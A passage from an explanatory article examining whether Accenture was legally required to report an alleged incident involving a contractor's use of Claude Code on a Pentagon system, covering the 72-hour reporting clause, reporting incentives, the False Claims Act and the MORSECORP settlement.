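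Somebody at Accenture may have reported the incident another way, by telling the office that ran the system or the contracting officer, without the sources knowing. A company needs a special digital certificate to file through the portal, so most of the contractor's colleagues could not have filed a report or seen one. If the contractor worked for a smaller firm that Accenture had hired, that firm had to report directly to the Pentagon and give Accenture the report number. Where the 72-hour clause applies, a phone call to an official isn't enough, so a call would count only if some other rule governed the incident.

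Accenture may have decided that the events were not a cyber incident and so did not need to be reported. The clause's definitions are broad, so a lack of evidence that passwords reached the website would not be enough to support that decision. Accenture would need to show, for example, that the agent never worked in the real environment, or that the contractor used a test server with no protected information and no useful logins. If the contractor did give the agent an administrator's login to a system full of CUI, this explanation is very weak.

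Accenture's lawyers may have concluded that a different clause applied because the government owned and ran the system, so the 72-hour duty never arose. If so, nobody may have filed a report, as the sources say, without breaching the 72-hour clause. Confirming this would require the contract, to show who operated the system and what Accenture had to do instead. It would also require evidence that Accenture did it, since its claim covers all its obligations and not just one clause.

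The argument about the governing clause is probably Accenture's best legal defence, because it could succeed even if WIRED's sources are right about every event. It is also the least reassuring for the public, because a company could then stay quiet about a serious exposure for longer depending on who owned the server. Accenture would be in a much better position if it had reported the incident promptly without the sources knowing. It could disclose the date of such a report without describing the network, though it may need the Pentagon's permission.

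### Incentives to report or stay quiet

Matt Triner called the alleged incident "absolutely one that would need to be reported", although he told WIRED that a company can lose contracts by admitting to an incident. The retellings don't mention which rule he had in mind, so his view is better evidence of what people in the industry expect than of what this contract required.

The Pentagon's rules are meant to make contractors less afraid to report incidents. Under the Department of War memo, officials must not treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that a contractor's security was inadequate. They must also consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging compliance and protect the contractor's confidential information.

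That protection is limited. An official can still consider the incident as part of an overall assessment, and a report may lead investigators to other failures. A customer who has lost confidence in a company can also choose a competitor when the contract ends. The people who first learn of an incident may have more to lose than the company does, since a project manager could lose a job over a problem that the company would survive.

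The False Claims Act is the main federal law against cheating the government out of money. It covers companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A company that volunteers what it knows within 30 days and cooperates fully may owe as little as double the loss.

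Failing to report an incident isn't automatically a false claim. The government would need to connect the failure to payment, for instance by showing that Accenture billed for work while falsely stating that it met the contract's security terms, and that the truth would have mattered to the officials who paid. Private individuals, including employees of a company that conceals an incident, can also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money. No outlet has reported such a case over the alleged Claude Code incident, but courts keep these private lawsuits secret at first.

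The defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of cybersecurity failures in its Army and Air Force contracts, the Justice Department announced in March 2025. One allegation was that it had used an outside company to host its email without ensuring that the host met the FedRAMP "moderate" standard. Using a personal AI account on a contractor's own system would probably break the same cloud rule. The case concerned years of alleged failures across a company, not one person's account, so it doesn't indicate what Accenture might owe.

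A payment like that would be minor for a company of Accenture's size, at less than 1 percent of the nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts that WIRED counted. Losing the contracts or being suspended from government work would cost far more. Both are possible after an honest report, as Triner warned, but they are more likely if officials discover that a company hid an incident.
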